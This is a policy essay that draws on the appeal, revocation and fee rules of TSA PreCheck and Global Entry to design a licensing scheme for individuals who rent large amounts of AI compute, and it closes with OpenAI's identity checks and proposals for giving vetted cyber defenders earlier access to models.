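The identity part of an approval could last five years, with Rap Back running throughout, because a person's fingerprints and date of birth stay the same. Only the allowance would expire after a year. To renew it, the developer would confirm the project, list who has access and explain any large change in use, and an officer would review the answers alongside the total in the register. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours a year, half as long as the initial interviews.

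The agency should also tie the size of an allowance to the project. Someone who needs 10^23 operations this year shouldn't automatically get the individual maximum of 10^24. They can apply for more when they need it, and by then the agency will know more about what that much compute can do.

Cutting everyone's allowance sixfold each year to keep pace would be a mistake. In the example, work that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^20 after five years, which costs around $225 at the H100 prices used earlier. An allowance that small would be useless for most research, and the limit would be pointless because people without any approval could rent as much. If the scheme required no approval below 10^22 operations, the work would fall under that threshold after about two and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the general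 point that monitors have to cover more and more compute to detect the same capability. For individuals, that would eventually mean vetting students and hobbyists, and at some point a government would do better to protect against the capability in other ways.

Expiry also needs gentler handling than in PreCheck. A traveler whose membership lapses joins the ordinary line, but a developer whose allowance lapses during a training run could lose weeks of work. The provider should let the run finish if the register has already set aside the compute for it, but refuse to start another until the developer renews.

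## Correcting mistakes and revoking approval

A developer can plan for an expiry date, but a refusal or revocation may come without warning, and the agency is sometimes wrong. TSA and CBP both let people request a review. TSA will only correct errors in a person's record, while CBP can also decide that its original decision was too strict.

### What can go wrong and where to complain

People dispute these decisions for four main reasons. The agency may have matched them to somebody else's record. The record may be theirs but incomplete, such as one that shows an arrest but not the later dismissal. The record may be complete and correct, but the agency judged it too harshly. Or the agency may have acted for a reason unrelated to risk.

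| Problem | PreCheck | Global Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The record belongs to someone else | Ask TSA for a correction | Ask the CBP Ombudsman to reconsider |
| The record is incomplete | Send TSA the missing court papers | Send the Ombudsman the missing court papers |
| The record is right but the decision seems harsh | No exceptions, though the person can reapply once a time limit has passed | The Ombudsman can make an exception |
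| The reason has nothing to do with risk | No procedure designed for this | The Ombudsman can reverse the decision |

When TSA finds someone ineligible, it first sends a preliminary letter. According to GAO's *Trusted Traveler Programs*, the letter may name the offense, its approximate date and what TSA knows about the court case. The person has 60 days to ask for what TSA calls a correction of record, after which the decision becomes final. Evidence that the person has reformed can't change the decision, because TSA considers only whether the record meets its criteria.

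CBP posts its letter to the traveler's online account, where the traveler can upload a request and supporting documents. The CBP Ombudsman, an office within the agency, has sole discretion over the outcome. It considers how serious an offense was, how long ago it happened and how the person has behaved since, so it can admit someone with a decades-old conviction who doesn't technically qualify. Travelers can also talk to a supervisor at an enrollment center.

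DHS runs a separate office, the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, for anyone who has trouble at airports or borders. It handles complaints from people whom officers have wrongly delayed, searched or kept off a flight, including those confused with someone on the terrorist watchlist. Travelers who use it receive a redress number to add to bookings, which helps the government tell them apart from people with similar names.

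The redress program plays only a small role in membership decisions. Its staff may help establish an applicant's identity when TSA suspects a mix-up. For Global Entry members, it mostly helps with technical problems, including those with cards and kiosks, while the Ombudsman usually resolves cases of mistaken identity. GAO does not report how many trusted traveler cases the program handles or how long they take.

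TSA and CBP officials told GAO that misidentification is extremely rare, which is plausible once an agency has someone's fingerprints. But officials would often learn of a mix-up only if the person complained, so mix-ups could be more common than they think.

### How often TSA gets it wrong

TSA expects 5,026,170 PreCheck applications in fiscal year 2026, including renewals. It estimates the number of corrections as follows:

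5,026,170 applications × 0.07% ≈ 3,500 people initially found ineligible

3,500 people × 27% ≈ 950 requests for a correction

950 requests × 6 hours = 5,700 hours of applicants' time

GAO's figures for an earlier period are similar. From fiscal year 2020 through the second quarter of fiscal year 2023, TSA denied about 7,400 of roughly 12 million applications, or 0.06 percent, and 2,238 applicants asked for a correction. GAO doesn't make clear whether the 7,400 includes people who later succeeded. About 30 percent of those refused asked for a correction if it does, and about 25 percent if it doesn't, compared with 27 percent in TSA's figures.

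The results of the requests are much better evidence of how many refusals are mistakes than the 0.07 percent refusal rate. Of the 2,238 applicants who made a request, 1,685 (75 percent) showed that they were eligible. If that rate still holds, about 710 of this year's 950 requests will succeed, and those applicants would make up a fifth of everyone TSA initially found ineligible.

A fifth is probably a minimum, because nobody rechecks the roughly 2,570 people who don't ask. Many presumably know their record is accurate. Others may have missed the mailed letter or decided that a shorter airport line wasn't worth the paperwork. TSA's figures also leave out people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

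Existing members seek corrections less often than applicants do. TSA revoked about 6,600 memberships in the period GAO studied, and 946 members sought a correction, about one for every seven revocations. Of those, 73 percent kept their membership, nearly the same success rate as applicants. Members may seek fewer corrections because recurrent vetting tends to pick up recent arrests and convictions, which they already know about.

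TSA took ten days on average to decide a request. Collecting the papers can take far longer, since courts in several places may hold them. TSA extrapolated the six-hour figure from customer service inquiries and concedes that it lacks "full visibility" into the time people spend. It values applicants' time at $48.05 an hour, so six hours is worth $288, more than three times the average enrollment fee.

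### Reconsideration at CBP

CBP refuses people about 40 times as often as TSA does. In the period GAO studied, CBP denied about 183,000 applicants, or 2.4 percent, across its four programs, and the Ombudsman reviewed 76,183 requests concerning denials and revocations.

The Ombudsman ruled for the traveler in 39 percent of these requests, but only about 23 percent led directly to membership, either for a new applicant or through reinstatement. In the other 16 percent, the Ombudsman cleared the denial so that the traveler could have an interview, which the traveler might still fail. The chance of winning an appeal is therefore lower than the 39 percent that travel blogs often quote.

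Some of the travelers who won reversals had accurate records that the Ombudsman chose to forgive, which TSA's procedure doesn't allow. The high number of reversals therefore doesn't prove that CBP's officers make more mistakes than TSA's.

CBP also tells people less. Its letters may cite only "criminality" or inaccurate information, without naming the offense or the wrong answer. Some give the reason as "other," which can mean that CBP isn't allowed to disclose it. In GAO's example, a traveler has a connection to a known drug smuggler, and CBP can't tell the traveler that it knows.

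CBP's regulation requires it to tell refused applicants how to find out more. The agency accidentally dropped those instructions when it redesigned its letters in 2018 and restored them in June 2024, according to GAO's follow-up to *Trusted Traveler Programs*. The letters now direct applicants to contact an enrollment center or the CBP Information Center, or to file a Freedom of Information Act request. Applicants who learn why they were refused can respond, but CBP can still withhold the reason.

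### Whether revocations are rising

Global Entry revocations have risen, according to CBP data that Bloomberg obtained through a public records request. One Mile at a Time's *People Are Mysteriously Losing Global Entry At An Increasing Rate* reports 17,291 revocations in 2024, 47 percent more than in 2023. It also reports that revocations have increased 144 percent since 2020, while membership grew 83 percent to about 13 million.

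The 144 percent figure may be a projection, because View from the Wing's *More Travelers Are Being Kicked Out of Global Entry Than Approved* quotes Bloomberg as saying revocations were "on pace" to increase by that much. The blog's headline is wrong because it is based on growth rates rather than numbers of people. Membership grew by about six million over the period, while CBP revoked a few tens of thousands of memberships at most.

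If the 144 percent describes 2024, an individual member's risk rose by about a third, from roughly 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 750. Even then, the comparison is unreliable, because the pandemic kept most people from crossing borders in 2020, so they had fewer chances to break customs rules.

The data don't show why CBP revoked more memberships. One Mile at a Time theorizes that newer members travel less and know the rules less well. The increase through 2024 came before the disputes over immigration enforcement described below, so it isn't evidence that CBP was revoking memberships for political reasons.

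### The exclusion of New York

In February 2020, DHS stopped New York residents from joining or renewing Global Entry and CBP's other three programs. New York had recently allowed undocumented immigrants to get driver's licenses and barred its motor vehicle department from sharing records with immigration agencies. DHS argued that CBP couldn't properly vet New Yorkers without those records. New York sued, arguing that DHS was punishing residents for a state law it disliked.

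In April the state amended the law to allow the sharing of records for trusted traveler applicants. DHS lifted the exclusion in July, and the government's lawyers admitted the department had given the court inaccurate information. Some other states and territories also withheld the records, but CBP had kept accepting their residents. In October 2020, a federal judge ruled in *New York v. Wolf* that the exclusion had been unlawful.

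The ordinary routes for correcting mistakes did not help New Yorkers, because nobody had found anything wrong with their individual records. Ending the exclusion took more than five months and a lawsuit by a state government, whose lawyers could compare New York's treatment with that of other states. A single applicant would have had trouble gathering that evidence.

### The immigration observers' lawsuit

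The current dispute concerns people who watch and record immigration agents. Bloomberg Law's *Woman Says Anti-ICE Activity Cost Global Entry Credentials* (2026) reported on a January court declaration by Nicole Cleland, who lives near Minneapolis. Cleland said she lost her fast-track airport credentials after encountering a Border Patrol agent on January 10 while tracking federal agents with a neighborhood group. The agent told her that he had facial recognition and that his body camera was recording.

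On July 24, Cleland joined two other women and a privacy group in suing DHS and two of its agencies, CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), in federal court in San Diego. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that DHS adopted a secret policy of collecting records on peaceful protesters and observers and that it used those records to retaliate.

By the plaintiffs' account, the three women had similar experiences:

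| Plaintiff | Encounter with agents | Revocation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacquelyn Ivey | November 18, 2025, in Charlotte | 10 days later | Ombudsman reinstated her on March 17, 2026, 13 days after a news story |
| Nicole Cleland | January 10, 2026, near Minneapolis | 3 days later | Not reinstated when she sued |
| Anna Walker | April 1, 2026, in San Diego | 5 days later | Reinstated on April 10, the day after a reporter asked DHS about her |

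Cleland had been a member since 2014, and CBP had approved her again in 2024, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Woman who lost Global Entry after Border Patrol encounter sues federal government* (2026). She says her notice gave no reason. She told a Minneapolis television station, "It isn't about losing that privilege, it is about how I lost the privilege." According to the lawsuit, she has stopped observing agents because she fears arrest.

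HuffPost found other observers with similar stories. Agents accused them of trespassing or impeding the agents' work but didn't arrest them, and they later lost Global Entry. One man said his wife had lost hers too, and he suspected it was because both their names were on the car's registration.

The government has said little publicly about the revocations. DHS did not immediately respond to HuffPost. The agent who stopped Cleland accused her of "impeding" his work, which she denies. In an April letter to a member of Congress, ICE's acting director said that agents gather information to identify the people they engage with, even those they don't arrest, and that the agency treats this information as an official record. The passages that the Electronic Privacy Information Center quotes from the letter don't explain why anyone lost Global Entry.

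The three women probably lost their Global Entry memberships because of something agents recorded, since the timing makes coincidence unlikely. At the 2024 rate, a typical member has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of losing membership in any given ten days. Even if 10,000 members had encounters like theirs, on average fewer than one would lose membership by chance within ten days.

That still does not prove retaliation. An agent who sincerely believed that an observer was obstructing him might have filed a report that CBP's continuous vetting then picked up. CBP checks members against new records even when they have no travel planned, and its rules let it drop anyone it no longer considers low risk. It is for the court to decide whether officials meant to punish the women for watching. *Electronic Privacy Information Center et al. v. DHS*, a page by Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms,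 lists the case as active and shows only the complaint in its timeline.

Even if officials acted in good faith, the two reinstatements are not very reassuring. Ivey waited three and a half months. Walker waited four days, but only after a reporter had sent DHS her name and date of birth. Neither woman received an explanation or confirmation that the government had deleted the record behind her revocation. If that record is still in the system, it could trigger another revocation.

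### What the courts require

The government usually describes trusted traveler membership as a privilege. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to provide due process before it takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a government benefit counts as property only if the person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. Such a claim is hard to show when CBP may refuse membership at its sole discretion.

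Members have two better arguments. One is that an agency can't withdraw even a privilege for an unconstitutional reason. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny a benefit because of a person's protected speech. The observers' First Amendment claim follows this reasoning, so they don't have to prove that anyone was entitled to Global Entry.

The other argument relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Judges have disagreed about whether it covers trusted traveler decisions. In *Roberts v. Napolitano* (2011), a federal court in Washington held that Global Entry decisions were left to the agency's discretion. In *Jajati v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that judges could review CBP's revocation of a SENTRI membership,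 because the program's rules gave them a standard to apply. The San Diego court has to follow that decision.

The government might argue that Ivey and Walker have nothing left to sue over. It made a similar argument after taking Yonas Fikre, an American, off the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding flights. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same conduct. That ruling should help the two women, who say they have no assurance against another revocation.

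A person has a stronger claim to due process when they need an approval to earn a living. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state could not suspend a driver's license without a fair procedure, partly because the license might be essential to the holder's livelihood. Courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interests, including cost.

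A traveler who loses PreCheck has to wait in a longer line, so courts may not require many procedural protections. Losing compute approval would be more like losing a driver's license if developers couldn't rent large amounts of compute without it. The rest of this section is inference about what protections a compute approval scheme should provide.

### When losing approval stops a developer's work

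Suppose a developer has committed to renting 100 H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each. If the agency suspends her approval, she loses $6,000 a day on chips she can't use. TSA takes ten days on average to decide a correction, and a wait that long would cost her $60,000. If she waited as long as Ivey did, she would lose about $650,000, and her company might not survive.

Before it withdraws approval, the agency should tell the developer by email and through the compute provider, not just by posting a letter to an online account. It should skip advance notice only if waiting would create a specific danger, such as when a thief appears to be using the account.

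The notice should identify the record or conduct the agency is relying on, with dates, rather than just citing "criminality," so that the developer can recognize a mistake. If the agency thinks the developer lied about a project, it should say which statement was false and what the provider's records showed instead.

It should also explain why it thinks the developer was responsible. A stolen access key could make an innocent person look dangerous, much as the observer's wife may have lost her Global Entry because of a shared car registration. The record of hardware-key approvals would help show whether the developer placed the orders herself.

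The 60 days TSA allows for a response would be reasonable for developers too, since courts can be slow to send records. But the agency vetting compute users also needs deadlines. It could have ten days to decide a simple correction and 30 to decide a dispute about someone's conduct. If it missed a deadline, the developer's approval should stay in force or resume until it decided. With only a few hundred refusals a year, the agency could also request missing court records itself.

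While a dispute is pending, the developer should normally be able to finish current runs, as with an expired allowance, but not start larger ones. If the agency suspends all access in an emergency, the provider should keep the developer's data and partly trained models so that she can resume later. The suspension should end after perhaps two weeks unless an independent reviewer extends it.

A compute program could also use milder penalties than the travel programs do. TSA either admits a person to PreCheck or doesn't, but a compute agency could cut an allowance from 10^24 operations to 10^23, or require advance approval for each job. Either would often be fairer than a complete refusal when someone has an old conviction or an unclear project description.

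An ombudsman inside the agency is useful for correcting mistakes quickly, but a developer who may lose her business should be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. TSA already gives port workers and hazardous materials drivers more ways to appeal than it gives PreCheck applicants. These workers and drivers can take many refusals to an administrative law judge who isn't part of the team that made the decision, and eventually to a federal appeals court.

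A compute scheme could copy that procedure with few judges. If it had 10,000 applicants a year and refused them at CBP's rate of 2.4 percent, it would refuse 240 people. Even if all of them appealed and each case took a judge ten hours, the appeals would take 2,400 hours a year, which is work for between one and two full-time judges.

After a successful appeal, the agency should also correct or delete the underlying record, or attach a note that stops it from triggering the same alert again, and restore access at every provider at once. During the dispute, the agency should tell providers only what the developer may rent, not what it suspects, because a provider that hears an accusation may drop the developer permanently.

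### Evidence the developer can't see

Intelligence records would make several of these protections hard to provide. An agency that suspects a developer of working for a foreign government may be unable to give its reasons without exposing an informant or revealing that it has intercepted messages. The developer then can't point out that the agency has confused her with someone else, or that there is an innocent explanation.

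The No Fly List shows that a mistake can go uncorrected for years when it is kept secret. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, sued after police detained her at San Francisco's airport in 2005. The case eventually revealed that an FBI agent had misunderstood the instructions on a form and put her on the list by marking the wrong boxes. She could have contested an accusation, but she had no way to guess that this had happened. A judge ordered the government to correct its records in 2014, eight years after she sued.

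Courts have forced some disclosure. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon found the procedure for challenging a No Fly listing inadequate because it gave travelers neither reasons nor a meaningful chance to respond. DHS revised the procedure in 2015. The department now tells US citizens and permanent residents who can't board a flight whether they are on the list, and can give them an unclassified summary of the reasons if it decides that security permits.

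A compute scheme could go further by letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the full file and argue for the developer before a judge. The lawyer could check dates, names and the quality of the source. But the lawyer usually couldn't discuss the secret parts with the developer, who may be the only person who knows why an accusation is false. A developer who has a common name, or whose former colleague is the real suspect, could lose the case because of this restriction.

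Secret evidence should be enough to suspend a developer's access for a short time. It should be enough by itself for a permanent refusal only if a judge has reviewed it and the developer has received at least a summary. This rule might sometimes force the government to choose between revealing more than it wants to and letting a suspected agent keep some access. The government could reduce the danger by lowering the developer's compute allowance and watching the account more closely, or by bringing criminal charges if it had the evidence.

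### Preventing political revocations

Compute approval would give officials considerable power over anyone who needed it. They could threaten a researcher who criticized the government's AI policy, or a founder whose larger competitor had friends in office. They could also use a group of developers to pressure a state, as DHS did with New York's travelers.

The law creating a scheme should forbid the agency from considering lawful speech, protest, publication or litigation, but a ban alone won't be enough. The Privacy Act already restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement activity, and the observers' case is partly about whether DHS obeyed the Act.

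A compute agency should receive only the kinds of records that its published criteria mention, so that unrelated records can't trigger a review. It needs to know about a new hacking conviction or sanctions listing, but it has no obvious need for an immigration agent's photograph of someone's license plate. CBP's continuous vetting draws on a much broader system, so an encounter that has nothing to do with travel can affect a traveler's membership. A named official at the compute agency should also sign each revocation.

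The agency should have to issue a public rule before excluding a group, with time for comments and a court challenge before the rule takes effect. It should also publish how many people it refuses or removes each year, the reasons, and how many win on appeal. A developer who suspects a political motive will rarely find written evidence of it. She may be able to prove her case only by showing that the agency treated similar people differently, so the independent reviewer should be able to demand those people's files.

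## Setting fees and paying for the checks

Interviews, appeals and a shared register all cost money. In PreCheck the applicants pay, because the law requires TSA to charge a non-refundable fee that covers the program's costs. The fee is under $100 because millions of people share those costs. A compute scheme funded the same way might have to charge each person well over $1,000.

### Where the PreCheck fee goes

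The fee has three parts. In a notice about renewal prices, TSA (2024) gives its own part as $42.75 and the FBI's as $11.25, and the enrollment provider keeps the rest. For someone who enrolls with IDEMIA, the cheapest of the three, that works out as

$76.75 = $42.75 (TSA) + $11.25 (FBI) + $22.75 (IDEMIA)

TSA's part of the fee pays for checking records, deciding on the application, issuing the number and watching for new records afterward. It also pays for research and for expanding the Touchless ID lanes, so members who never use those lanes still help fund them. The FBI's part covers the fingerprint search and the Rap Back subscription. The provider's part covers its enrollment centers, staff and software.

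The table combines TSA's 2025 price lists for IDEMIA with 2026 prices from CLEAR and from Telos' *Is TSA PreCheck Worth It* (2026). The last column shows what remains of a new applicant's fee after TSA and the FBI take their shares.

| Provider | New enrollment | Online renewal | In-person renewal | Provider's part of a new enrollment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEMIA | $76.75 | $58.75 | $66.75 | $22.75 |
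| CLEAR | $79.95 | $69.95 | $79.95 | $25.95 |
| Telos | $85.00 | $69.95 | $58.75 | $31.00 |

Global Entry costs $120 for five years, according to The Washington Times (2026).

PreCheck's price has changed little since 2013, when everyone paid $85. The pandemic reduced revenue, which TSA (2021) estimated was $65 million below expectations between April 2020 and March 2021. The agency had cut only about $20 million from its operating costs. It then set its share of the fee at $42.75, which it expected to bring in an extra $44 million by fiscal year 2025. IDEMIA cut its price for new members to $78 in 2022 and has since lowered it slightly more. Telos still charges the original $85, although US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 percent since 2013.

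TSA now assumes average fees of $80 for a new enrollment, $66 for an online renewal and $68.50 for an in-person renewal. It multiplies these by the number of applications it expects and adds small charges for extra photographs and fingerprints, which gives about $379 million in projected fees for fiscal year 2026. It expects $547 million in 2028, when many more memberships come up for renewal. At $42.75 per application, TSA's share of the 2026 total would be about $215 million. The FBI would get at least $31 million, leaving roughly $130 million for the three companies.

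### Complaints about the price

An applicant can pay $76.75 or $85 for the same TSA decision, and the whole $8.25 difference goes to the enrollment provider. In its agreements with the providers, TSA lets them set their own prices and services so that they have something to compete on. The difference is easy to defend if the more expensive provider has the nearer counter. TSA values applicants' time at $48.05 an hour, so a trip that is about ten minutes shorter makes up for the higher price.

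Online renewal prices are harder to defend, because the location of the counter doesn't matter. The FBI waives its $11.25 fee when a member renews with the same company before the membership expires. IDEMIA's contract requires it to pass that saving on to the member, but TSA acknowledges that its agreements with the other companies don't. IDEMIA charges $58.75 online, $11.25 less than the $70 it used to charge, while CLEAR and Telos both charge $69.95. Telos charges less for renewing in person, although that presumably costs it more to provide.

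TSA doesn't refund applicants it refuses. It has done the work by then, and refunds would let people who know they are ineligible apply for free. But refunding $80 to each of the roughly 3,500 people TSA expects to find initially ineligible this year would cost only about $280,000, or six cents per application. The no-refund rule's one real advantage is that TSA gets the same fee whether or not it approves an applicant.

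Bundles make the price harder to see. CLEAR refunds the full $79.95 PreCheck fee to people who also join CLEAR+, its private membership service. CLEAR+ then renews at $219 a year, so someone who joined for the free PreCheck and forgot to cancel would pay nearly three times what they had saved. CLEAR sells the two together, but tells customers in a footnote that CLEAR+ is not associated with the PreCheck application program.

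Many travelers never notice the fee because a credit card reimburses it, and the bank presumably recovers the cost through its annual fees. TSA points renewing members to such cards. Reimbursed cardholders have little reason to choose the cheapest provider, which may partly explain why one provider can charge $85 while another charges $76.75.

Some people pay money that never reaches TSA or its providers. When IDEMIA cut its price in 2022, TSA told applicants to make sure they were on a .gov site to avoid "fraudulent websites and unnecessary fees." Lookalike sites can charge for passing along a form that the applicant could have filled in directly. Checking for a .gov address doesn't always help, because the enrollment companies' own pages have commercial addresses. A compute scheme could avoid the problem by taking every application and payment on one government site.

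### Global Entry's 17-day suspension

Members who have paid can still lose the service. Funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed on February 14, 2026, after Democrats and the White House failed to agree on immigration enforcement. On the evening of February 21, the department announced that it would close PreCheck lanes and Global Entry the next day. It wanted to "refocus Department personnel on the majority of travelers," according to AP's *TSA shuts down Global Entry as the partial government shutdown drags on* (2026).

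By Sunday the department had dropped the PreCheck closure. Thrifty Traveler's *Global Entry shutdown update* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the White House had overruled Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. Global Entry still closed at 6 a.m. that day. BAL's *DHS shutdown update* (2026) quotes instructions sending members to the ordinary lanes for citizens, permanent residents or visitors. CBP kept interviewing new applicants, although members could no longer use the service at US airports.

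The department reopened Global Entry at 5 a.m. on March 11, during the shutdown (Bloomberg Government, *Global Entry Lanes Reinstated Despite DHS' Ongoing Shutdown*, 2026).

Rosen (2026), a Democratic senator from Nevada, objected that members' fees, not annual appropriations, pay for most of both programs, and asked Noem for the legal basis of the suspension. Saving staff time was also a doubtful reason for the suspension, because Global Entry itself saves staff time. Office of Senator Warner's *Warner Slams Global Entry Suspension* (2026) cites the administration's own figures for 2025, which show that more than 18 million travelers used Global Entry, saving over 300,000 hours of officers' time, or about a minute per traveler. At that rate, a 17-day closure would add around 14,000 hours to CBP officers' work. Both programs had run through the 43-day shutdown of the previous autumn, which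 weakens any argument the department could make that it needed to move officers from quiet Global Entry lanes to crowded ordinary ones.

Members benefit from the program only when the government staffs the lane. The fees couldn't fully protect the program because they don't guarantee the wages of border officers, who were working without pay.

There is no sign that members received compensation. The Points Guy's *Global Entry resumes following suspension* mentions neither a refund nor an extension. Wagenberg (2026), in *TSA PreCheck & Global Entry*, explains that airline refund rules don't apply to government agencies, and that federal law blocks most damages claims over discretionary decisions such as suspending a program. Members could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that would be far too slow. Wagenberg wants Congress to exempt the programs from shutdowns and to require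 a refund or a longer membership after any suspension.

Seventeen days of a $120 membership are worth $1.12, so most members lost very little money. A similar pause in a compute scheme could be ruinous. The developer in the earlier example, who was paying $6,000 a day for chips she couldn't use, would lose $102,000. The law should keep existing approvals valid during a funding lapse and let the agency run the register from fees it has already collected. This would be easier than at an airport because automated checks at compute providers don't need an officer at each counter.

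### What each compute applicant might cost

Suppose a compute scheme has fixed costs of $30 million a year. This is an assumption, not an estimate from anyone's budget. It would have to cover the register, secure software, a core staff of engineers and investigators, audits and legal work, most of which cost about the same for a thousand applicants as for fifty thousand. Suppose also that the agency handles 20,000 applications a year, made up of 10,000 new ones and 10,000 yearly reviews of existing allowances. Then

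$30,000,000 ÷ 20,000 applications = $1,500 per application

TSA forecasts an average of 6.3 million PreCheck applications a year over three years. Spread over that many applications, the same $30 million comes to about $5 each. The next table varies both assumptions.

| Applications a year | $10 million fixed cost | $30 million fixed cost | $60 million fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | $1.60 | $4.80 | $9.50 |
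| 100,000 | $100 | $300 | $600 |
| 20,000 | $500 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

Work on individual cases would add little to the cost. The interviews, yearly reviews and appeals described in earlier sections would take about 9,900 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is just under $1 million, or $50 per application. New applicants would also need a fingerprint search and an identity check, which would cost perhaps $40 at PreCheck's prices. Cutting interviews would save almost nothing and would remove the step most likely to catch a false project description.

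A flat $1,500 fee burdens small users far more than large ones. It adds almost 9 percent to the cost of renting $17,500 of compute, which buys about 10^22 operations at the prices used earlier, but less than a tenth of a percent to a $1.75 million order. Researchers with small budgets also have the most reason to avoid the fee, by staying just below the threshold or splitting their orders.

### Who should pay

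If applicants pay, as in PreCheck, the agency has income that doesn't depend on Congress each year, and the fee discourages frivolous applications. But the agency would gain from making more people apply, so it shouldn't set the threshold by itself. Its income would also be fragile, because if applications halved, the fee would have to double, and some of the remaining applicants might then give up. PreCheck survived the pandemic because millions of people started flying again, but a scheme with 20,000 applications would be much less able to survive a similar drop.

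Students and independent researchers would do worst under this arrangement. In May, TSA (2026) took $20 off the PreCheck fee for new applicants aged 30 and under, and CLEAR takes $25 off for military spouses. Discounts of that size wouldn't help much with a $1,500 bill. If the agency waived the fee for 5,000 of the 20,000 applications, the others would have to pay $2,000 each.

A second option is for somebody else to pay the applicant's fee. The federal rule on vetting drivers who carry hazardous materials, reproduced by J. J. Keller, lets either the driver or the employer pay. A university could pay for its students, and a foundation that gives away compute could include the fee in the grant. This option would leave out independent researchers who have neither a university nor a grant.

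Compute providers could easily afford the $1,500, which is small compared with most of the orders in question. But a provider that pays voluntarily will pay for the customers it expects to spend the most. It may also ask for something in return, such as a year's commitment, much as CLEAR uses a free PreCheck enrollment to sell subscriptions. If a few large providers paid most of the agency's bills, they would have some influence over how strict it was.

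A compulsory levy on rentals would avoid most of this, because each provider would owe the same percentage whether or not the agency approved a customer. If 20,000 approved users each rented $100,000 of compute a year, a levy of 1.5 percent would raise the $30 million. Someone renting $20,000 of compute would pay about $300 if the provider passed on the full cost. Extending the levy to companies' rentals would make the rate far lower, though the companies could fairly object that they were paying to vet other people.

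Taxpayers could also pay. The public would get much of the benefit if vetting prevented a disaster, and a free application would exclude nobody for lack of money. But some applicants will be wealthy founders who need no subsidy, and the agency would have to ask Congress for its budget every year. A funding lapse could stop new approvals, and a hostile administration could cut the agency's funding without changing any rule.

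The best arrangement is probably to cover the fixed costs with a levy and charge each applicant around $100 for their own case, with a waiver for people who can't afford it. Applicants should pay the fee whatever the outcome, since an agency that earned money only from approvals would have a reason to approve. The agency should refund the fee when it refuses someone by mistake and later reverses the decision.

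### Reusing checks the government has already done

Many applicants would already have PreCheck, Global Entry or a security clearance, so it seems wasteful to vet them again. The travel programs avoid some of this duplication. Global Entry members get PreCheck screening without paying TSA extra. CBP charges $17.37 for certain required fingerprint checks, but PRIA's *CBP to Charge Fee for Required Fingerprint Checks* reports that the fee doesn't apply when TSA has supplied usable prints.

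Reusing a person's existing results would save a compute scheme little. Even if all 10,000 new applicants already had PreCheck, and their PreCheck results replaced the whole $80 process, the scheme would save $800,000 a year, less than 3 percent of the assumed fixed cost. The real savings would probably be lower, because the FBI can charge again when a PreCheck member renews through a different enrollment company, and it might well charge a different agency too.

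An existing approval also covers only part of what the compute agency needs to know. TSA does not ask applicants how they plan to use 500 chips, so the agency would still need its own interview and yearly review.

Sharing systems could save much more than sharing results. TSA kept PreCheck's starting costs down by building on its existing systems for vetting transportation workers. If using TSA's enrollment software and case-handling system halved a compute agency's fixed costs to $15 million, the cost per application would fall from $1,500 to $750. The two programs would need to keep their decisions separate. Otherwise, a traveler who lost Global Entry over undeclared food or an encounter with an immigration agent might also have their training run stopped.

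## How AI companies vet individual users now

OpenAI and Anthropic already vet individuals without relying on a government agency. They check who a person is, then let approved people use their models for security work that the models would otherwise refuse. These programs control access to finished AI models, not to rented chips, so someone they turn away can still rent as many chips as a provider will supply. They are still the closest working equivalent to a trusted traveler program for individual AI users.

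### OpenAI's first identity check

OpenAI began in April 2025 with a simpler check called Verified Organization. Developers had to complete it to use the company's most advanced models through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), they needed a valid government ID from a country OpenAI supported, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

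OpenAI's organization verification identified a person rather than an organization. The 90-day limit on reusing an ID made it harder for someone to open many accounts, or to return under a new company name right after a ban, but it also obstructed ordinary customers. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a developer who had verified a personal account couldn't then verify the business that needed the newest models. The advice in reply was to wait 90 days or use a different ID. Using a colleague's passport would satisfy the rule, but OpenAI would then know less about who was using the account.

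The rule has since become stricter. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. OpenAI accepts only original, physical documents, so a mobile driver's license does not qualify, even though TSA is moving its own members toward phone credentials.

A compute provider could use the same rule to stop a customer from dividing a project among several accounts, though not among several providers.

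### Why defenders might get stronger tools

Also in 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued in *Asymmetry by Design* that AI companies should give some customers more powerful tools than others, a policy it called differential access. A model that finds software flaws helps both the companies that repair them and the criminals who exploit them. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers may strike before defenders finish their repairs. Withholding it from everyone deprives defenders of its help, and attackers may eventually get something equivalent elsewhere. The institute therefore wanted defenders to have priority. It proposed wide access to low-risk capabilities, managed access to riskier ones, and no access by default to the most dangerous, with exceptions for trusted defenders.

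OpenAI gave a similar reason for its own program in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It expected many companies to release models with strong hacking abilities soon, including models anyone could download, and wanted defenders to have a head start. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

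A head start helps only if defenders use it to repair the flaws they find. The vetting also has to be quick, or the head start will run out while applicants wait. And it has to be accurate, because a criminal who wins approval gets the best tools when the fewest systems have been repaired.

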